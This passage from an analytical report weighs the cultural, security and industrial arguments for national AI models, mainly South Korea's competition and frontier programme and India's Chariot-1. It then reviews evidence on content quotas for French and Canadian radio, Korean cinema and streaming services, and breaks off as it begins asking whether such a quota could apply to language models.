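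Motif had by far the best score on the index but came last overall. It complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The lead shrank because the index's 100-point scale counted for 25 points in the overall score, and all the teams had agreed to the scoring in advance.

Motif's other complaint, about the user ratings, is stronger. It asked whether the testers knew which company had made each model, because people might favour a famous name. Kan and colleagues say that none of the user testing was blind. Without the user ratings, LG would have gone out instead, with 50.1 points to SK Telecom's 51.5, Motif's 51.7 and Upstage's 51.8. Leaving out only the public's ratings or only the experts' marks would not have changed the outcome.

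Another possible explanation is that Motif had tuned its model to the index. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, and it found no evidence of systematic memorisation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). A model can still be good at difficult coding tasks but unpleasant to use, so the users may have noticed something the index missed.

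The experts' marks are hard to check. *LG Corp. Ranks First in Expert Evaluations by Dokpamo* (Kim, 2026) quotes one specialist who suspected that the ministry had excluded the people who best understood model development because they had ties to the contestants. Kan and colleagues also heard that reviewers worried that Motif's foreign investors might take its technology abroad. Kan and colleagues found this odd, since the competition required teams to publish their technical components.

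The ministry's reasons for its choice were mostly about industry. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry praised SK Telecom for large commercial deployments and Upstage for its work with a Korean chip company and a Korean web portal. Ryu said that Motif had done less well on "usability and applicability". The ministry eliminated Motif even though its model ranked tenth in the world and was the best from any country except the United States and China, which counts against prestige as the main motive.

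### How much of the score measured Korean culture

No part of the scoring dealt specifically with Korean history, customs or values. The closest was the Korean-language portion of the NIA test, which also covered mathematics, general knowledge, long-passage comprehension, task execution, reliability, safety and social safety. If all eight areas had counted equally, Korean would have been worth just under two points out of 100.

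The areas probably did not count equally, because Upstage's total was higher than SK Telecom's before the ministry converted the results to a 15-point scale and lower afterwards. But the exact weight hardly matters, because only 0.7 points separated the best team from the worst on the whole NIA test. LG beat Motif by 0.1 points on that test and by 3.2 points overall.

Other parts of the assessment may have measured some cultural knowledge. The general knowledge questions might include Korean topics, and the ministry says that the NIA test takes account of Korean context. Members of the public might also have marked down a model that gave tactless advice about a mother-in-law. None of the published scores reports cultural knowledge separately.

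Older models from Naver and LG scored far below GPT-4o on questions about Korea, so the fact that the four Korean companies were training on Korean text probably did not make it unnecessary to test their models on the subject. If the ministry had been mainly worried about foreign models getting Korea wrong, it would surely have wanted to check whether its own models got it right. It could have added an exam on Korean life for a tiny fraction of the budget.

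### The 4.7 trillion won frontier programme

By autumn, the government doubted that its original plan was ambitious enough. In October the ministry announced a separate programme to build a frontier model, meaning one that competes with the most capable in the world. The proposed public investment is 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), roughly ten times the budget of the first project.

The Korean government plans to buy shares in the venture instead of giving grants, so the public would receive part of any profit. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that about 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest processors and 0.8 trillion for training data. Companies would have to match the public money with private funds. *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) reports that the contest is open to newcomers as well as the surviving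 teams.

None of this was final when it was announced. Parliament was due to vote on the 2027 budget in December, and the ministry hoped to choose a developer as early as February and begin work in March, according to IT之家's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026).

Korean officials justify the programme mainly on security grounds. They say the competition changed completely in April, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that Korea needed a frontier model to respond to cybersecurity threats and to solve problems nobody had been able to solve. Bae also warned that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without could grow much wider. The ministry plans to spend 83 per cent of the programme's money on foreign chips. Some of the data budget may go on Korean text, but officials have not presented culture as a reason for the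 programme.

The first project will continue, with its two winners due in February 2027. The winners can join the frontier programme or focus on models for particular industries. Bae defends having both, arguing that a factory or hospital may need a cheaper, more specialised model than a huge frontier one.

Critics doubt that the division will last. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University says in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) that companies and public bodies would use the better model if the frontier programme succeeded. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, rejects the explanation that circumstances changed. American and Chinese models were already improving when the first project began, and Han thinks Korea lacked a strategy.

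### India's programme

India also pays several teams to train models from scratch, but language plays a more visible role there. On 26 November 2026 the government launched Chariot-1, from one of the first four teams chosen under its IndiaAI Mission. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes a language model and a separate program that reads text aloud in English and ten Indian languages.

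Chariot's developers created a new way of writing Indian scripts for the model, mapping 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters. Mumbai looks completely different in Hindi and in Tamil, though the letters stand for much the same sounds. A tokeniser normally treats the two spellings as unrelated, so little of what a model learns about one script carries over to another.

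This tokeniser splits Indian text into up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's does. Performance in Indian languages rose by 5 to 8 per cent for the same amount of computing, with no loss in English or code. Fewer tokens also make a model cheaper to run, which matters if a government wants people to use it in Kannada or Odia.

This is a real attempt to remove one of the disadvantages that smaller languages have in training. But it concerns how efficiently a model processes a language, and the launch figures did not show how well Chariot-1 answers questions about Indian life. The ministry also presented the model as proof of the country's growing research capacity, so India has an industrial motive too.

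India's developers also have ties to American companies. Yew and colleagues report that Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers there. The Indian company Sarvam, which promises to process people's voices on Indian servers under Indian law, was a founding member of Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition for open models. Korea's Naver has since joined the coalition, citing sovereign AI as its reason (NAVER Cloud, 2026).

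### Jensen Huang's cultural argument

The best-known cultural argument for sovereign models comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who says that sovereign AI "codifies your culture". The most persuasive version of this argument is that a model's developers have to choose which text it learns from and which answers count as good. If foreigners make those choices, their sense of what is normal will shape the answers that people everywhere receive, so a country that wants a say has to make some of the choices itself.

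The post-training experiments partly support this, since a different set of example answers was enough to change the same small model's stance.

Huang also has a large commercial interest in persuading governments. Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports that sovereign AI accounts for about $30 billion, or 14 per cent, of Nvidia's revenue and could reach $200 billion in the coming years. James Landay, a member of their team, has said that the term came from Nvidia, "possibly as a motive to sell more chips". Kan and colleagues add that Nvidia risks depending on a handful of huge customers, several of which are designing their own chips. Selling to governments would reduce that dependence.

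Huang may be right about culture even though he sells chips, but the evidence supports buying text and writing example answers much more strongly than it supports buying chips. In Sweden, a newspaper archive and a cheap training method doubled a small model's score on facts about the country. A government that accepts everything Huang says about culture could reasonably spend most of the money on archives, translators and native-speaking raters, and then adapt an open-weight model on rented machines.

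### Continuity of access and bargaining power

The security argument holds up better. Kan and colleagues point out that the United States government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 and delayed the release of two OpenAI models. They expect more restrictions as models become more powerful, and think it plausible that the companies will eventually stop offering outsiders direct access to their best ones. (Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on chips and data centres to investors, so it also has an interest in large building projects.)

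Open-weight models only partly protect a country, because nobody can guarantee that the next version will be open, and licences are becoming stricter. The Chinese developer Moonshot, for example, requires companies that earn more than $20 million a year from running models for others to sign a separate agreement before offering its Kimi K3. Kan and colleagues conclude that only a country that trains its own model on its own processors is fully protected.

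Building a sovereign model may be less expensive than it sounds. The computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost an estimated $15 million. That is small compared with what it would cost a public health service to lose a system it relies on, though the estimate leaves out salaries, data and the cost of keeping up with newer models.

A national model could also help a government negotiate. A buyer with a tolerable alternative can refuse a bad price or an unwelcome condition, even if it rarely uses that alternative. The argument is sensible, but it is hard to find a case in which a sovereign model demonstrably won a country better terms. A country can also bargain with text. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how Iceland gave OpenAI good Icelandic data in return for access, as part of a partnership to preserve the language. With 400,000 people, Iceland has little money to offer a company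 of that size, but the company cannot easily get such data elsewhere.

Neither argument has much to do with culture, though access and culture get mixed up in Canada's debate too.

### Foreign chips, symbolic spending and sovereignty for sale

A country that builds its own model can still depend on foreign chips. Korea makes much of the world's computer memory, but its processor companies are well behind Nvidia, and the budget for its frontier programme reflects that. American export controls have already delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. The main alternative suppliers are also American, and switching suppliers is slow and expensive because developers have to rewrite much of their software.

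Dependence on foreign models is more dangerous than dependence on foreign processors, though. A company can withdraw a model over the internet in an afternoon. Processors already in a Korean data centre will keep working for years, so a government would have some time to respond if supplies were cut off.

The dependence is more serious when a government buys a service instead of equipment. OpenAI offers countries local versions of its models and data centres on their own soil, but those countries cannot inspect or retrain the underlying model. OpenAI has also shelved its British data-centre project, which left the UK government's plans exposed to one company's decision. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend that governments seek a wider choice of suppliers, partly through open-source AI, and avoid treating sovereignty as a goal in itself.

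Thorbecke objects in the Taipei Times that most countries will spend a great deal for a "largely symbolic payoff". She describes Egune AI, a Mongolian company that began because foreign chatbots handled Mongolian badly. Its founder says its latest model understands Mongolian text and culture as well as a local does, but the model had only about 20,000 daily users, compared with around 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Thorbecke would rather see governments pay for useful tools in health care and public services, built on models that can run locally, wherever those models come from.

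Thorbecke called it a near-impossible task to train a model from scratch that could compete with companies like OpenAI, Alibaba or DeepSeek, but less than a year later a tiny Korean start-up had produced one of the ten best in the world by the index's ranking. The Korean ministry does seem to have moved towards Thorbecke's view on usefulness, since it now wants the first project to concentrate on industrial applications. The Mongolian case is a weaker example than it looks. If foreign companies ignore a language because the market is too small, a public subsidy may be the only way to get a good model in it, and 20,000 daily users is respectable for a country of about three and a half million people.

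Yew and colleagues object to companies selling sovereignty as a product. They compare this with the early 20th century, when British and American oil companies in the Middle East described their agreements as partnerships. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company responded to disputes over control by proposing new formulas for calculating royalties. The two sides then negotiated over the formulas instead of who should run the industry. Yew and colleagues think "sovereign" cloud services could have a similar effect. A government that gets a list of technical features, such as local storage and encryption, may stop asking whether the supplier can still switch the service off.

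The comparison has limits, which they acknowledge. Oil companies came to buy a country's oil, whereas AI companies come to sell. But countries that host AI companies do provide land, electricity and data. And even when later oil contracts gave oil-producing countries more formal ownership, many lacked the expertise to check what the companies were doing.

Yew and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much technology a supplier transfers. Korea's insistence on training from scratch looks more reasonable by this standard than it did in Naver's case, because the engineers at Motif and its rivals now know how to build a large model. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain instead had the Chinese company MiniMax build its new Arabic model. The model may serve Arabic speakers very well, but most of the knowledge of how to make the next one is presumably still in China.

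## What content quotas did for radio, film and streaming

A government worried about foreign culture can pay domestic companies to build an alternative, as South Korea and India do with language models. It can also order companies, whether domestic or foreign-owned, to offer domestic work alongside foreign work. Radio stations, television channels and cinemas have had to meet such content quotas for decades. *Strategic responses to cultural quotas* (Kyle and Niu, 2017) cites a 2008 count in which fewer than 30 countries had no content quotas.

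People often judge a quota by how much domestic work a broadcaster offers, but that is only a means to something else. A quota might affect:

- supply, which is how many domestic works artists and companies produce;
- exposure, which is how much of that work people actually hear or watch;
- demand, which is what people choose when nobody restricts the choice;
- variety, which is how many different works and styles are on offer.

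A station that plays one French song four times a day instead of twice gives French music more airtime and probably more exposure. But this doesn't increase the supply or variety of French music, and listeners may not come to like it any better.

### How a quota works

Lawmakers who write a quota have to decide who must obey it, which works count as domestic, what to measure and who checks compliance. France's radio quota, passed in 1994, applies to public and private stations, though at different levels. A song counts if its words are mostly in French, so a French-language song by a Belgian or Senegalese singer helps a station meet the quota, while an English-language song by a French band does not.

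The French rule counts only airtime between 6.30 am (8.00 at weekends) and 10.30 pm, when audiences are likely to be large. A company called Yacast logs what the stations play, and the broadcasting regulator checks the logs every month. According to Kyle and Niu, the regulator found seven to ten violations a year and punished them mildly.

Stations with young audiences generally have lower quotas. In March 2016, after some stations complained that they could not reach 40 per cent, France lowered their quota to 35 per cent. That left 13 stations with a quota of 35 per cent, 14 with 40, and three with 50 or 60. Each station must also give between 7.5 and 25 per cent of its airtime to new music.

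Canada has had a radio quota since 1971, but it is for music of Canadian origin, in any language. Origin can be harder to establish than language. Avril Lavigne, for example, was born in Canada but recorded her first album in the United States. *Pop Internationalism* (Ferreira and Waldfogel, 2010), a study of the pop charts in 22 countries, therefore classes her as American. *Faddists, enthusiasts and Canadian divas* (Richardson and Wilkie, 2013) lists her among Canadian singers who may have become indistinguishable from American ones. Her origin wouldn't matter for a French station's quota, because she sings in English.

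### French radio at busy and quiet times

The French rule counts minutes rather than listeners, so commercial stations have some choice over when to play French songs. They earn money from advertising, so they lose more when listeners switch off at rush hour than late in the evening. A station whose audience prefers songs in English does best to play those at the busiest times and the French ones later.

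Suppose a station has 300,000 listeners during an hour at its peak and 100,000 during an off-peak hour. It plays 30 per cent French music at the peak and 50 per cent off-peak. The average is 40 per cent, which meets a 40 per cent quota. But more people were listening when the French share was low, so the French share of what they heard is smaller:

exposure = (0.30 × 300,000 + 0.50 × 100,000) ÷ 400,000 = 35 per cent

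Kyle and Niu looked for this behaviour in 11.5 million plays by 34 French stations between January 2013 and April 2016. They combined the playlists with estimates of each station's audience for each quarter-hour. On average, a quarter-hour contained 3.1 minutes of French-language music, 6.8 minutes of English-language music and about five minutes of talk and advertising.

The quota clearly affected what stations played. During the hours when it applied, they played about 1.4 to 1.6 more minutes of French-language music per quarter-hour than at other times, depending on how the researchers calculated it. English-language music fell by about as much. Fun Radio's share of French-language music was very low outside quota hours but steadily high during them.

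Timing was harder to study because, when French songs coincide with small audiences, the station may have scheduled them for a quiet time, or the songs may have driven listeners away. Kyle and Niu therefore used only changes in audience size that were predictable from the time of day and the calendar, such as the peaks during commuting hours. When the audience grew by a factor of about 2.7, stations played 0.28 minutes less French music per quarter-hour, or roughly 10 per cent of the average. They cut English-language music by only 3 per cent, and filled the freed time with talk and advertising.

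This is much milder than the behaviour in the worked example. The estimate implies that a real station whose audience tripled would cut French music by about 0.3 minutes, say from 4.0 to 3.7. If the smaller and larger audiences each lasted equally long, French music would get only about 2 per cent less exposure than if the station had spread the same minutes evenly.

Kyle and Niu also compared the actual audience for French music with the audience it would have had if every station had met its quota exactly in every quarter-hour. The actual audience was well below this level on private stations and above it on public ones. The comparison can't separate strategic scheduling from non-compliance as causes of the private shortfall, because most stations also failed to meet their quotas in full.

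The estimate of 1.4 to 1.6 extra minutes also needs some care, because it compares day with night under the quota rather than France with and without one. Stations that must limit English songs during the day may play more of them at night, which would exaggerate the difference. Listeners at 8 a.m. may also have different tastes from those at 10 p.m., and stations would then change their playlists even if the two audiences were the same size.

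If a quota is meant to support musicians, playing their songs when few people are listening may help them nearly as much as playing them at peak times. French stations pay between 3 and 4 per cent of their advertising revenue in music fees, whatever they play, and the collecting bodies divide the money among artists by number of plays. A singer can therefore earn royalties from a song that few people hear, though those plays will do less for her record sales.

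### Listeners who change station

Listeners can also avoid domestic music by switching stations. Richardson (2004), in *Cultural quotas in broadcasting II*, models this with two commercial stations and a population whose tastes range evenly from only local music to only foreign music. Listeners can divide their time between the stations to get closer to the mix they like, and they all dislike advertisements. Without a quota, one station plays 95 per cent local music and the other 5 per cent, and half of the music people hear is local.

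A quota forces the second station to play more local music, which moves it closer to the middle of public taste and draws listeners away from the first station. With a quota of 62 per cent, the first station plays only local music but keeps just about a third of the audience. Local music then makes up 81 per cent of what the stations play and about 74 per cent of what people hear.

Exposure therefore rises in the model, but by less than airtime. The gap might be larger in practice, because Richardson assumes that everyone keeps listening to one of the two stations, while French listeners can switch to a streaming app.

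In Richardson's model, listeners gain from a moderate quota, but mainly because stations become more alike and carry less advertising. Stations and advertisers together lose more than listeners gain, so total welfare falls. A quota can still be worthwhile if hearing local music has a wider benefit that people ignore when they choose a station, such as keeping a shared culture alive. Supporters of quotas believe it does, which a model of advertising can't confirm or rule out.

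A public station that plays only local music might achieve the same exposure as a quota with less loss of welfare, depending on what the station costs to run. The French results fit this idea quite well, since public stations gave French music more exposure than their quotas implied. These stations depend less on advertising and have less reason to schedule French songs for hours when few people are listening.

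### More airtime for fewer songs

Some of the French stations that complained about the 40 per cent quota were playing a small number of French songs over and over. *How Broadcasting Quotas Harm Program Diversity* (Perona, 2010) cites research by Ranaivoson finding that the average song went from 3.3 plays a week in 1997 to 6.6 in 2005. French-language music's share of airtime also grew, but by less, so the number of different French songs must have fallen. By 2008, about three-quarters of all plays came from 2.4 per cent of titles.

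Perona explains this by treating a quota as a cut in the station's airtime. In the model, each listener likes one genre and wants to hear both foreign and domestic songs in it. A station has to play enough of a genre to keep its fans listening, so it serves the most popular genres first and works down the list until it runs out of airtime.

Suppose a radio station has room for 420 plays a week, and fans of any genre will stay tuned if they hear four foreign songs and two domestic ones. Each genre then needs six plays, so the station can serve 70 genres. A quota then makes the station cut the foreign songs to three per genre. Fans don't regard a domestic song as a perfect replacement for a foreign one, so the station needs two more domestic songs per genre to keep them. Each genre now takes seven plays, and there is room for only 60 genres. Domestic music has gone from a third of airtime to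 four-sevenths, but the station no longer plays the ten least popular genres.

Competition makes the loss worse in Perona's model because rival stations concentrate on the largest groups of listeners. The result depends on domestic and foreign songs being imperfect substitutes. If fans of a genre were just as happy with either, the station could swap one for the other and keep all 70 genres.

The French figures are weaker evidence for this mechanism than they appear. The quota took effect in 1996 and the series starts in 1997, so it can't show what playlists were like before the quota. Perona also doesn't compare France with a country that had no quota, where stations might have shortened their playlists anyway for commercial reasons. (Perona gives the French quota as 60 per cent, although most stations had to meet 40 or 35.) Still, the stations' own complaints suggest that the rule did lead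 to repetition.

Perona's model has exactly one domestic song in each genre, so nobody can record a new one. This leaves out the main way quotas are supposed to help. Supporters argue that guaranteed airplay makes it profitable to record more domestic music.

### New bands and Canadian divas

In Richardson and Wilkie's model, record companies decide how many new domestic bands to sign. Most new bands fail, and the companies hope to profit from the few that succeed. Some listeners, called faddists, buy only records by established acts, while others, called enthusiasts, also buy records by new bands and enjoy having more of them to choose from.

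When a quota limits foreign music, stations give the spare airtime to established domestic bands, which then sell more records. Because success is now more profitable, record companies sign more newcomers, and after a few years there are more established domestic bands. In this model, a quota increases the supply of domestic bands even if it requires stations to play existing stars.

Companies sign the new bands in genres where foreign acts dominate, because a quota has the most effect there. It changes nothing in genres where stations already play mostly domestic acts. As a result, domestic music as a whole comes to sound more like foreign music. Richardson and Wilkie call this the "Canadian divas" effect, referring to Celine Dion and Shania Twain as well as Lavigne.

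Kyle and Niu reproduce an hour of the playlist of Skyrock, a French station, from March 2015. Five of the 13 songs were in French, and all five, including one called "Fresh Prince", were by rappers or singers from the rap scene. French rap has its own slang, subjects and stars, and many French people would call it part of their culture, though it might disappoint someone who wanted the quota to protect the tradition of Édith Piaf. The language test at least ensures that French musicians who borrow an American style do so in French.

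Richardson and Wilkie find that a mild quota, set just above the share of domestic music that stations would play anyway, makes people better off overall. If stations would have played 30 per cent domestic music, for example, a mild quota would be 31 or 32 per cent. The quota helps because record companies otherwise sign too few new bands. They consider their own profits but not the pleasure that listeners get from a wider choice.

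This conclusion depends on conditions that may not hold. In the basic model, stations can divide airtime into pieces as small as they like, so a mild quota reduces the time given to each foreign band without pushing any off the air. But if a band needs a minimum amount of airtime to be worth playing, even a mild quota removes some foreign bands. Fans of established music lose variety at first and recover it only if enough new domestic bands succeed. Richardson and Wilkie note that a subsidy for signing new bands would address the underlying problem more directly.

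Their model does not support a separate quota for new music. In the model, people listen to less radio under such a quota because stations no longer play the mix they prefer. Nor does the quota encourage record companies to sign more bands, because each company handles all the new bands in its genre, and extra sales for one band reduce sales for another. That result would be less certain if several companies competed within a genre. In France, stations already played more new music than the quota required, so they did not change their schedules to comply.

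### Domestic music in the charts

To measure demand, researchers need to look beyond the radio to what people buy. Ferreira and Waldfogel collected 1.2 million chart entries from 22 countries, going back to 1960 where they could, and identified each artist's nationality to estimate the domestic share of each country's music consumption. The table compares the four countries that had radio quotas with some that had none.

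| Country | Radio quota | Domestic share of music consumption, 2003–2007 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | 48.1 |
| Canada | Yes | 31.2 |
| New Zealand | Yes | 16.1 |
| Australia | Yes | 13.4 |
| Finland | No | 76.4 |
| Sweden | No | 58.8 |
| Germany | No | 34.2 |
| Norway | No | 33.2 |
| Austria | No | 9.6 |

(Kyle and Niu count New Zealand among the countries without a quota, probably because its targets were voluntary.)

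We can learn little about quotas from the levels alone, partly because countries may adopt quotas when their own music is struggling. Language also affects the levels. Australian, New Zealand and Canadian music has to compete with British and American music in English, and Austrian music with German music, while Finnish music has almost no foreign competition in its own language.

Ferreira and Waldfogel studied how domestic artists' share of each country's music market changed after the country introduced a quota, allowing for trends common to all the countries and for the spread of the internet and local versions of MTV. Their estimate implies that going from no quota to a 40 per cent quota is associated with a domestic share about 80 per cent higher (a rise of about 0.6 in its natural logarithm). For example, a share of 25 per cent would rise to about 45 per cent.

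Two checks support the estimate. Radio quotas were not associated with a higher domestic share of cinema revenue, so they probably did not just reflect a country's growing attachment to its own culture in general. The timing also fits, because the same pattern did not appear in domestic shares five years earlier.

But the estimate is based on only four countries, and governments that impose quotas may also support their musicians in other ways. Domestic music's share also grew in countries without quotas. Across all 22 countries, it rose from less than half in the 1980s to almost 70 per cent in 2007, with increases in Sweden, Brazil and the United States. Fears that global media would wipe out local music seem to have been wrong for that period.

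After a country introduced a quota, its music also became more popular in other countries, by about 0.39 log points on average. French music did particularly well in Belgium. Ferreira and Waldfogel take these gains abroad as a sign that protected music can compete in the market, which would fit Richardson and Wilkie's idea that quotas lead to more and better domestic acts.

French music also gained in Belgium, where French broadcasting law doesn't apply, so it may have become more popular for reasons unrelated to the quota, such as a good generation of rappers. Some of the rise in France would then have happened anyway. The gain in France was 0.36 log points larger than the gain abroad, but with so few cases the researchers could not distinguish the difference from zero. If the quota's main effect were to push songs at a captive audience, the gain should have been clearly larger in France.

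### Cinema and the Korean screen quota

Films cost far more to make than songs, so the results for music may not apply to film. A singer in Helsinki can record an album cheaply, but a Finnish film has to recover its costs from a small market while competing with films made for the whole world. In 2001, Hollywood took 64 per cent of cinema revenue in the 15 countries then in the European Union, according to figures that Ferreira and Waldfogel cite.

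Richardson describes a model by Francois and van Ypersele that gives an argument for protection that applies especially to film. In the model, most people enjoy Hollywood films to a similar degree, while a minority value a particular director's work very highly. A cinema that can't charge these enthusiasts much more than everyone else may earn more by showing Hollywood films, even if the enthusiasts would lose more than other people would gain. Restricting Hollywood imports can then make people better off at home, and sometimes abroad too, because enthusiasts in both countries get films that nobody would otherwise have made.

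South Korea's quota required each cinema to show Korean films for a minimum number of days a year. In 2006, under pressure from the United States during talks on a free trade agreement, the government halved the requirement from 146 days to 73. Korean films lost audience share over the next two years but then recovered, and for most of the 2010s they accounted for about half of the country's cinema ticket sales.

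Opponents of quotas can reasonably point out that the Korean film industry survived the cut. The later success of Korean films also suggests that the reduced quota had stopped mattering much. The new quota was 73 days, a fifth of the year, and a cinema that sells half its tickets for Korean films will easily exceed that without a law.

Korea's original quota may still have helped by keeping the industry going until its films were popular enough to do without one, which is the usual argument for protecting a young industry. The government also subsidised film-making, and large Korean companies invested in production and cinemas. Comparing one country before and after 2006 can't separate the effects of the quota, the subsidies and the investment.

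Broader studies of film quotas disagree about diversity, perhaps because they measure different things. Kyle and Niu cite a study by Ren of films from 78 countries between 2000 and 2007, which found that quotas and limits on investment increased the diversity of local films. They also cite a study by Masood, which found that Brazil's cinema quota reduced the diversity of imported films. This may be because a cinema that has to give up some of its foreign films will probably keep Hollywood blockbusters and drop films such as Iranian dramas.

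### Why airtime quotas do not fit streaming

A radio station can play only one song at a time, so a minute of French music takes a minute away from something else. A streaming service has no shared airtime to divide, because it offers millions of songs at once and lets each user choose. Music Canada's *Laying a Foundation for Success* (2024), written for the Canadian recording industry by a former chief economist of Spotify, concludes that quotas will not work for streaming. The author claims to have no stake in the matter, but Music Canada, the industry body that published the paper, has one.

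Streaming also gives some idea of what people choose when a quota doesn't affect the playlist. The British innovation foundation Nesta compared several online music platforms and found that domestic music generally had a lower share of consumption online. The difference was considerable in France and Canada, perhaps because their radio quotas had raised exposure more than lasting demand. But the share was also somewhat lower in the United States and Britain, which had no quotas to explain it. Nesta found no difference in Australia or New Zealand, which it counts as having airplay quotas. Online listeners may simply have been younger, with different tastes.

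Governments have responded with rules that measure things other than airtime. The table compares these rules with the airtime quota and shows how a company could easily comply with each while doing little for domestic culture.

| Rule | What the regulator counts | An easy way to comply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airtime quota | Minutes or plays | Repeat a few songs, or play them at quiet times | French radio |
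| Catalogue share | Titles available | Buy cheap old titles, or remove foreign ones | EU video services |
| Investment duty | Money spent | Fund only the safest projects that qualify | France and Australia |
| Discoverability rule | How easily users can find domestic works | Add a section that few people open | Quebec, once its rules are in force |

### Catalogue shares

The European Union requires on-demand video services to devote at least 30 per cent of their catalogues to European works and to give those works prominence. This is the closest equivalent to a broadcast quota, but it controls what a service offers rather than what people watch, so a film counts towards the 30 per cent even if nobody watches it.

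A service can also meet the target by shrinking its catalogue. Suppose it has 10,000 titles, of which 2,000 are European. It could reach 30 per cent by adding about 1,430 European titles or by removing about 3,330 non-European ones. Removing titles may well be cheaper, but it doesn't give viewers more choice or send some money to European producers, as adding them would.

Small countries have a further reason to doubt the quota's value, since it counts all European works together. A service in Denmark can meet it with French, German and Spanish films and offer hardly anything in Danish. The prominence requirement may matter more than the percentage, because viewers can't choose a title they never see. A proper test would compare the European share of viewing before and after each country adopted the rule, and would count national works separately.

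### Investment duties

An investment duty requires a streaming service to spend a certain amount on domestic productions, so it acts directly on supply. It may also increase exposure more than a catalogue share does, because a company that has to spend the money anyway would rather make something people want to watch.

France sets particularly detailed duties. In May 2026 its regulator raised the amount Prime Video must invest in French productions each year from €40 million to €90 million, according to Paoli-Lebailly (2026), in *France*. The figure will rise to €110 million if Amazon gains the right to show films less than 12 months after their cinema release. Netflix says it sets aside €250 million a year for French series, films and documentaries.

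Since January 2026, streaming services have also had to put 20 per cent of this kind of spending into animation, documentaries and live shows. The French government wants variety, which a spending target alone would not guarantee. Netflix, Disney+ and Prime Video have challenged the rule in France's highest administrative court. Netflix objects that the rule suddenly doubles its obligation in these genres, applies only to streaming services and steers its programming regardless of what the public wants.

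These figures show how much companies must spend, not how much the duty adds to their spending. Netflix would presumably make some French series without any law, since it has French subscribers to keep and a hit can sell abroad. If it would have spent €200 million anyway, the duty has added €50 million. A duty could also raise prices for French actors and studios if their supply can't grow quickly, and then spending would rise faster than the number of films.

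Australia passed a similar law in late 2025, requiring large streaming services to spend the equivalent of about 10 per cent of their Australian programme budgets on new local drama, documentaries and other qualifying programmes. It is too early to tell how much of this they would have spent anyway.

Canada has gone in the other direction, at least for now. Mark Carney's government cancelled the levies that the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, had planned for services such as Netflix and Amazon Prime, according to *Le Bloc veut le retour des redevances* (Jubinville, 2026). In October 2026 the Bloc québécois, which represents Quebec's interests in the federal parliament, brought a motion to reinstate the levies. *Le Bloc réclame les 600 M$ promis aux artistes* (Saint-Arnaud, 2026) reports that the party also demanded the $600 million promised to artists.

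### Quebec's right to discoverability

In December 2025 Quebec's National Assembly unanimously adopted Bill 109, which lets the provincial government impose discoverability rules on streaming services, regulating what users can easily find. The culture minister, Mathieu Lacombe, had argued that "the more digital technology advances, the more our culture recedes", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025).

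Québec's enacted law adds an unusual right to the province's human rights charter. Everyone has a right to "discoverability of and access to original French-language cultural content", within limits that other laws set. The law covers music and video services and makers of smart televisions and other connected devices, according to Blakes' *Bill 109 Passes*. Including device makers is sensible, because a television's home screen can determine which services and programmes people notice first.

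Services will have to register with the government and let users easily set their interfaces to French. A new Discoverability Office in the culture ministry will check compliance, the trade publication Cartt.ca reports. The government can also regulate the presence, proportion, promotion and discoverability of French-language works. Because it can regulate proportion, Bill 109 could also become a catalogue quota. In September 2026, during the provincial election campaign, the Parti Québécois proposed a French-language share of 30 per cent on large platforms, according to *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone* (Plante, 2026).

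The law was still not in force in August 2026, because the government had not yet set up the office or decided which services to cover and what to require of them. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposes it. In *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S*, Geist (2026) argues that the law is unconstitutional because broadcasting is a federal responsibility, and predicts that the federal government will support a legal challenge. He also expects services to meet any required proportion by cutting their English-language catalogues, much like the hypothetical service that removed 3,330 titles.

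American pressure adds to the uncertainty. When trade talks between Canada and the United States broke down in August 2026, Carney mentioned American demands about culture and the French language. Canada's ambassador confirmed that the dispute included French-language content on American streaming services, although the United States denied that French was a concern. As in South Korea 20 years earlier, trade negotiators may decide what happens to a cultural rule before anyone has measured its effects.

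A discoverability rule leaves the final choice to users, which is both its appeal and its weakness. If a service shows a row of French-language films to a million people and 2 per cent of them choose one, the rule has produced 20,000 viewings. The percentage might be far lower among people who have never watched anything in French. A regulator that counts only how often the row appears would miss this difference, much as the French radio quota does not distinguish between rush hour and a quiet evening.

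The way a service chooses its recommendations matters too. Music Canada's paper describes Canadify, an app made to publicise Spotify's Canadian launch. Someone who searched for the British band Radiohead got similar-sounding Canadian acts, such as Arcade Fire and Broken Social Scene. This introduces people to domestic music gently, and probably more effectively than a separate Canadian section would. But it favours bands that sound like famous foreign ones, so it could encourage the imitation that Richardson and Wilkie expect from a radio quota.

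A quota's effect also depends heavily on how it defines domestic content. Arcade Fire comes from Montreal but sings mostly in English, so recommending it would satisfy a rule about Canadian music but do little to meet one about music in French. If Quebec's regulations take effect, researchers could compare what people stream there with what French speakers stream in New Brunswick and Ontario, before and after the change. They would need records of both what each service showed its users and what those users played to tell whether the rule had changed what people chose or only what appeared on their home screens.

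## Whether a content quota could work for a language model

A radio quota divides up limited airtime, which a language model doesn't have. A quota for a model would have to count something else, most obviously the tokens in its training text, the answers it gives or the sources it cites.

In *We Need More Canada in the Training Data*, an opening statement to a parliamentary committee, Geist (2025) argues that minimum content requirements "simply do not map onto AI" and could backfire by leading developers to leave out Canadian material. The statement is too short to explain why the requirements do not map onto AI, but some arithmetic shows most of the reason.

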